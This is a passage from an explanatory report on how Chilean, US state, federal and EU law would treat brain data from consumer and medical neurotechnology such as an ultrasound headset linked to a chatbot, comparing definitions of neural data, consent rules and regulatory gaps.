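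A separate Chilean bill, which has passed the Senate and would put the constitutional clause into practice, shows how strict rules could slow treatment. Belisario and colleagues report doctors' and scholars' concerns that it would ban BCIs for patients who cannot consent, including some who need one because they cannot communicate. The bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could also restrict deep brain stimulation or delay emergency care after a stroke. Belisario and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to move again, but a committee of the Chamber of Deputies held hearings on it in April 2026.

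Supporters of neurorights do not have to accept such a ban. UNESCO's Recommendation exempts life-threatening emergencies from its consent rules and encourages countries to fund medical neurotechnology. Lavazza wants stronger conditions only for devices with substantial potential for uses beyond their medical purpose, and wants patients to help decide which safeguards work. A consumer headset could therefore face stricter rules than a speech implant, which would be difficult for Merge Labs because it intends to develop one from the other.

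Yuste now also supports a less ambitious approach. In August 2025, he praised American states that had added neural data to their existing laws on sensitive data, calling this "fast and effective" because it avoids rewriting the law or debating distant scenarios. Bublitz had suggested a similar approach for the European Union in 2022, in the article where he told Yuste's campaign to stop lobbying.

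## Which laws would cover a consumer device, and where they leave gaps

Five American states have taken the approach that Yuste praised, protecting neural data through privacy law instead of a new human right. Colorado and California came first, in 2024. Connecticut and Montana followed in 2025 and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's legislature had passed a bill by July 2026, but the governor had not yet signed it. None of these laws specifically covers a headset that connects a brain to a chatbot, so protection for its user would depend on how a court interpreted the laws' fairly short definitions.

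### How the five states define neural data

Colorado, California and Connecticut added neural data to their consumer privacy laws, while Montana added it to a law on genetic data (Mathews, *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update*, 2025). Vermont included neural data in a new privacy act.

| State | What counts as neural data | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Information from "the measurement of the activity of an individual's central or peripheral nervous systems", if a device can process it | August 2024 |
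| California | Information from "measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system", unless a company has "inferred" it "from nonneural information" | January 2025 |
| Montana | Information from measuring either nervous system, including "data associated with neural activity", but not "information about the downstream physical effects of neural activity" | October 2025 |
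| Connecticut | Any information from measuring the activity of the "central nervous system" | July 2026 |
| Vermont | Any information "generated by measuring the activity of an individual's central nervous system" | January 2028 |

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves in the rest of the body. The difference hardly matters for a headset that scans the brain, but it would matter for AlterEgo's wearable, which takes readings from the face and throat. Colorado and California would probably protect those readings as neural data, while Connecticut and Vermont probably would not.

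Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) appears to define neural data broadly, but it protects that data as a type of "biological data", which it limits to data that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A company that decoded its users' commands without trying to identify anyone could argue that the law does not apply. The final wording is narrower than that of an earlier draft, Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which would have covered data that "could be used" for identification.

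However, the law also states, without any condition, that biological data includes neural data. Its opening findings add that neural data always contains information that may link it to a particular person. This broader reading fits the law's purpose better, but a company could reasonably argue against it until a court decides.

### Is a blood-flow reading neural data?

A company that wanted to avoid these laws could argue that its ultrasound headset measures circulation and only infers what the neurons are doing.

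This argument looks weak in Colorado, Connecticut and Vermont. EEG also measures neural activity indirectly, by recording the voltages that neurons produce at the scalp. Similarly, people say that a mercury thermometer measures temperature, although they are reading the length of a column of liquid. A company that advertised its headset as detecting brain activity would also find it awkward to argue in court that the headset does not measure any.

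California's wording is less certain because it excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information" without defining it. The law firm Cooley (2026) found the same omission in some bills that other states considered in 2026. The exclusion seems meant to leave out guesses about someone's mind based on, say, their typing. But if blood flow is nonneural information, the exclusion could also leave out everything a functional ultrasound headset infers about brain activity.

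Montana's wording gives a company its best argument that the law doesn't cover its headset. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) quotes the examples of downstream effects that accompany this type of definition: pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate. Extra blood flowing to active neurons is literally a downstream physical effect too. But an observer can measure all three listed effects without examining the brain, and the phrase "data associated with neural activity" seems meant to cover brain scans. A court would probably include the headset.

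No court appears to have ruled on the question. If Merge Labs developed molecular reporters, most of the doubt would disappear, because the echo would come from the neuron itself.

A still image of someone's blood vessels does not measure activity, so it may not be neural data in any of the five states. Vermont's act might still protect it, because its list of biometric data includes "vein patterns" that a company collects or uses to identify a specific person.

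### What Vermont and Connecticut require

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) will require a company to get a user's consent to process neural data, and accepting general terms of use will not count. The processing must also be "reasonably necessary" for the purposes for which the company collected the data. If a user withdraws consent, the company will have at most 15 days to stop. The act closely resembles the 2025 version of Connecticut's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*.

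It is unclear whether these rules would let Merge Labs train AI models on its users' recordings. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) suggests that a company could credibly defend training that improves the product a customer signed up for, but that training another company's model would be much harder to defend. A foundation model developed with OpenAI could fit both cases, because it could improve the headset and also serve other products. A company might try to solve the problem by listing AI training among its purposes from the start, but Cooley's only advice on this is to consult an experienced privacy lawyer.

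Vermont will also require companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train "large language models". Interaxon trained its brain foundation model on EEG, so the model is not obviously a language model, and a company training a similar one might not have to disclose that under this rule. The company would still have to say why it processes the data.

Selling neural data will also require consent. The act defines a sale as an exchange for "monetary or other valuable consideration", which could include giving OpenAI recordings in return for its help with foundation models. But transfers to an affiliate do not count as sales. OpenAI would be an affiliate if it controlled Merge Labs or if the same person controlled both companies, and a "controlling influence over the management" is enough for control. Since OpenAI's stake is unknown and its chief executive co-founded Merge Labs, outsiders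 cannot tell whether this exception would apply. The act also excludes transfers that are part of a merger or acquisition, which would cover recordings passed to a company that bought Merge Labs.

Vermont's act applies to any company that processes the sensitive data of at least 3,000 residents in a year, which Cooley calls a low bar. But Vermont has only about 650,000 residents, so a headset equally popular in every state would have nearly 1.6 million American users by the time it had 3,000 there, although the company might meet one of the act's other thresholds sooner. Connecticut's law sets no minimum number of residents for sensitive data, so it could apply from the first customer in the state.

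The first patients and their lawyers could make little use of the Vermont act. It exempts research that federal rules on clinical trials already cover, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until mid-2029, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix any correctable violation before taking action.

Vermont passed a second law whose wording is much closer to neurorights. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises rights to mental privacy, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". According to Cooley, legislators removed all the enforceable rules in the original bill, including a ban on devices bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. An advisory council must propose definitions and any further protections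 by 15 January 2027.

### California's three bills

California's legislature considered three bills on brain data in its 2025–26 session. The one most relevant to Merge Labs, SB 44, died on 2 February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025), the bill would have limited companies to using BCI data for the purpose for which they collected it and required them to delete it afterwards. This would have directly addressed the Muse case.

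The second bill, AB 1542, would have banned businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, including neural data. The advertising industry asked Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter to veto it, objecting that the ban would apply even when people had consented (Network Advertising Initiative, *AB 1542*, 2026). Newsom vetoed the bill, calling a "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

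The ban would have had less effect on large companies than on small ones. Farahany said in LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that neurotechnology companies were privately deciding whether to sell subscriptions, expensive devices, or cheap devices that make money from customers' brain data. She said a ban on sales might settle that question for a small company, but a large one such as Meta could keep the data and use it for its own personalised advertising. The ban could have stopped Merge Labs, a small company, from selling recordings to its very large partner, OpenAI, but perhaps not from handing them over if OpenAI bought the company.

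Newsom signed the third bill, AB 1883, on 30 September. It was one of several laws on AI at work that unions had sought (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotional state (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1883*). Employers can still use such tools to ensure safety, so headbands that detect drowsiness in truck drivers would probably remain legal. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, which would not deter a large employer unless it committed many violations or a court also awarded damages.

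### Federal powers

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data, and its Health Breach Notification Rule probably applies too, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. However, the FTC cannot directly regulate medical devices, and it has to judge unfairness and deception case by case.

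The FTC's easiest cases are against companies that break their promises. If Merge Labs advertised a headset as "privacy preserving" and then shared brain recordings without telling its customers, the FTC could base a case on that claim. In 2021, the commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Such an order would require much more of a company than rewriting its privacy policy, as Interaxon did. But the commission has to choose to bring a case, and Farahany worried that the White House had discouraged it from burdening AI companies.

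The MIND Act, which three senators introduced in September 2025, would require the FTC to study how to protect neural data and related information, such as heart rate and eye movements, that can reveal mental states. It would not regulate neurotechnology companies directly, and it does not appear to have become law.

### European law

EU law has no special category for neural data, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It applies whether a headset measures voltage or blood flow, and regardless of how many users the company has. The regulation gives extra protection to health data, and a company usually needs explicit consent to use such data in a consumer product.

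The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information can qualify for extra protection if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. A brain recording is not automatically health data, but one that revealed depression would probably qualify for this protection, even if the company described its product as a relaxation aid.

Removing names from recordings would not free Merge Labs from the GDPR if it could still link them to its customers. In September 2025, the same court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone. OpenAI could try to rely on this ruling if it received recordings without the key linking them to customers, but its case would be weaker if a person's blood vessels turned out to be as distinctive as a fingerprint.

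The EU's AI Act regulates what AI systems do, so it is more relevant to inferences. It bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Its introductory text says brain–machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. The ban would probably not cover a headset that nudged its wearer towards a slightly worse restaurant, because the harm would be too small.

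The Act also bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. At home, emotion recognition is legal, but it counts as high-risk and users must be told about it. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inferring "emotions or intentions", so it might include a headset that only decodes what its wearer intends to do. This may be broader than legislators meant. If the definition did include such a headset, the maker would eventually have to show that its AI could resist attacks such as altered inputs and poisoned training data. Researchers have already demonstrated such attacks with EEG.

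### One headset under four sets of rules

Suppose an adult uses an ultrasound headset at home to talk to ChatGPT. The headset produces a raw signal and a decoded command, and the software infers the wearer's mood. OpenAI keeps a log of the conversation. The table assumes that both companies are large enough for each law to apply, that the data is linked to the user's account, and that courts accept blood-flow readings as neural data.

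| Item | Colorado | California | Connecticut, and Vermont from 2028 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Probably sensitive: consent and deletion | Sensitive: opt-out of sale, and deletion | Sensitive: consent and deletion | Personal: deletion, and explicit consent if it reveals health |
| Decoded command | Personal, perhaps neural: deletion, and consent if neural | Personal, perhaps neural: opt-out of sale, and deletion | Personal, perhaps neural: deletion, and consent if neural | Personal: deletion, and consent or another legal basis |
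| Inferred mood | Personal: deletion, and consent if it indicates a mental health condition | Personal: opt-out of sale, but deletion is doubtful | Personal: deletion, and consent if it reveals a mental health condition | Personal: deletion, and explicit consent if it reveals health |
| Chatbot log | Personal: opt-out of sale, and deletion | Personal: opt-out of sale, and deletion | Personal: opt-out of sale, and deletion | Personal: deletion, and consent or another legal basis |

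All these deletion rights have exceptions. In most of these places, the company would need consent for a chatbot log too if it used the log to reveal something sensitive, such as the user's religion or health.

The decoded command is hard to classify. It comes from measuring the brain, so on a literal reading it is neural data, but once it reaches ChatGPT it looks the same as a typed message. Sending it to ChatGPT would not count as a sale under Vermont's act, because it excludes cases where someone "intentionally uses the controller to interact with a third party".

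California's "sensitive" label adds limited protection. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, people still have to opt out of the sale of sensitive information, just as they do for other personal information. The main extra right is to limit how a business uses sensitive information, and it applies only if the business uses the data to infer characteristics about the person. That right might therefore not cover data from a headset that only decoded commands, until its maker began using the data to infer moods.

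An inferred mood is hard to delete in California because the law lets people delete information that a business collected *from* them, and the business produced this inference itself. Vermont's deletion right is broader and covers data "obtained about" the consumer. Vermont also gives people access to inferences about them, unless doing so would reveal a trade secret.

An analysis by the California Legislature lists "the contents of private communications" as sensitive, but there is an exception when the business is the intended recipient of the message. OpenAI is the intended recipient of a conversation with ChatGPT, so the chatbot log would fall under that exception.

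### The inference gap

The laws focus on raw recordings. Ienca and Farahany told Scientific American that companies could still combine brain data with other digital data and sell the inferences they draw. Ienca said adding neural data to today's data economy would be like "giving steroids" to it.

Vermont's act supports their concern. Its definition of genetic data includes anything "extrapolated, derived, or inferred" from a sample, and its list of sensitive data includes information derived from biometric data, but its definition of neural data has no such phrase. Courts often assume that such an omission is deliberate. A company could therefore argue that a mood score is ordinary personal data, although a user could reply that "any information" from measuring the brain is broad enough to include it.

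Whether an inferred mood counts as sensitive may depend on how serious it is. In Vermont, an inference that someone has depression would be sensitive whatever its source, because it reveals a mental health condition. An inference that someone is bored, or reluctant to go to dinner, might not be, though advertisers would probably find it more useful from day to day.

There is still a good case for a narrow definition of neural data. Companies can tell fairly easily whether they measure the brain, but not whether their data might reveal a mental state. Colorado's legislature also gave a reason to treat the raw signal differently: users cannot choose what a recording of their brain discloses and are unlikely to know how much someone could decode from it later.

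Farahany acknowledged in LAist's article that keystrokes, social media activity and heart rate currently reveal more about workers than neural data does. A law that protected only neural data would not cover these more revealing sources.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by using a narrow definition to determine when a company needs consent to record, and a separate rule to limit what it infers about people's minds from any source. California's new workplace law does something similar by banning employers from both collecting neural data and inferring emotions. Its definition of neural data has the same exclusion as the consumer law's, but this matters less because the ban on inferring emotions applies whatever the source of the information. Californians do not have the same protection against the maker of a consumer headset.

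State laws also barely address the AI that interprets the data. Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect neural data itself, not regulate the algorithms that use it.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, wants to go beyond data protection. In a September 2026 statement published by the Ethics Advice Mechanism, it argues that "neuro-AI infrastructures" pose a different problem from the handling of individuals' data. It uses the term for the devices, models, cloud services, interfaces and business practices that together collect and use brain data. The group is especially concerned about feedback loops, in which a system infers someone's mental state, adapts to it and influences what the person thinks next.

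This approach fits the partnership between Merge Labs and OpenAI better than the state laws do. A user could validly consent to every transfer of data and still depend on one set of companies for the sensor, the decoder and the assistant. The approach's weakness is that "infrastructure" covers so much that it is hard to say what any one company would have to do. The group also accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it wants rules proportionate to both present and plausible future abilities.

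Farahany and her colleagues make the more specific proposal that BCI developers should have a fiduciary duty to act in their users' best interests, as lawyers must for their clients. A court could apply this duty to the assistant's behaviour without deciding whether a particular mood score is neural data. The duty would also create an obvious conflict for a company that made money from advertising.

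### The medical route and the wellness label

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Merge Labs' first products, which are for patients, would clearly qualify. An implant would generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an ethics board before its first human trial. A consumer headset that stimulated the brain should also count as a medical device, because changing how neurons fire affects how the body functions.

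A read-only headset for healthy people could avoid most of this. Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril in wellness neurotech* explains that in both the United States and the EU, the legal status of a low-risk device depends on what its maker claims it is for. Two identical headsets could face different rules if one were marketed as a treatment for anxiety and the other as a way to feel calm.

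Companies use this freedom extensively. The think tank used a language model to classify the websites of neurotechnology companies without medical clearance, and 45% were classified as medical and another 25% as borderline. The think tank acknowledges that these classifications may not match how a customer would read the websites. In a more direct check of 51 companies selling wellness products, it found that 19 gave no scientific evidence for their claims and only 17 gave evidence about their own device.

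An ultrasound headset may be harder to classify as a wellness product than an EEG headset. The FDA's wellness policy covers only low-risk products, which excludes implants and technologies that could be unsafe without specific controls. The agency already objects to companies that use ultrasound to make keepsake videos of fetuses. A separate federal law on radiation from electronic products also covers ultrasonic waves, so the FDA would have some authority over the ultrasound output even if the headset were not a medical device.

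The EU's medical device rules also apply to some brain stimulators with no medical purpose, but only those that use electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields. Ultrasound is none of these, so a consumer ultrasound stimulator might not be covered, even though the extension to non-medical devices seems intended for this kind of product.

The choice of route matters for security. Since 2023, companies seeking FDA clearance or approval for a connected device have had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that they have processes to keep the device secure, and list its software components. FDA guidance also recommends security testing. A reviewer with this evidence might well have noticed the shared credentials that exposed the sleep mask's users. The legal requirements apply to applications to market a device, but not to requests to run an early trial.

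A wellness headset would not have to go through that review. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will fill much of this gap from December 2027 by setting security requirements for connected products, including wearable health monitors that are not medical devices. The United States has no equally broad federal law.

Gene delivery would make the wellness route unrealistic. The FDA regulates gene therapies as biological products, so Merge Labs would need evidence that both the molecular reporter and the scanner were safe. The agency might review the two together as a combination product. It recommends monitoring trial participants for up to five years after a therapy that uses the virus AAV, and for 15 years after one that inserts genes into chromosomes.

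Reviewers also compare risks with benefits. A serious risk might be acceptable for someone who cannot speak, because they could gain so much from a fast interface. A healthy person who wants to stop typing has much less to gain, so this comparison may be the largest legal obstacle to the high-bandwidth consumer device that Merge Labs eventually wants to sell.

Medical approval would not settle the privacy questions, because the FDA mainly examines whether a device is safe and effective. Federal health privacy rules apply to healthcare providers and their contractors, not to every device maker.

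### Which demands the law already meets

Among Open MIC's requests, explicit consent has the most support in state law. Connecticut already requires consent for neural data, Colorado probably does, and Vermont will from 2028. Montana's law also requires informed consent and covers both consumer and medical uses, according to Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025). California, however, lets a company collect neural data from adults unless they refuse to provide it.

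These laws do not directly settle who owns brain data, a question raised in the Norwegian medical journal. They give people rights to obtain copies of their data, delete it and sometimes prevent its sale, which are probably more useful than ownership. The right to a copy would have addressed one of Girardi's complaints about Emotiv.

The Texas Orator's demand for independent audits has had less success. Vermont will require companies to assess the risks before they process neural data, but the companies will write these assessments themselves. The attorney general can demand to see them during an investigation, and they will remain confidential. The demand for whistleblower protection is partly met in the EU, which already protects people who report breaches of data protection and product safety rules.

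The laws barely address the concern that governments might demand access to brain data. The Vermont act exempts government bodies doing their ordinary work, and nothing in the definitions of neural data would stop a company from handing over recordings in response to a valid warrant.
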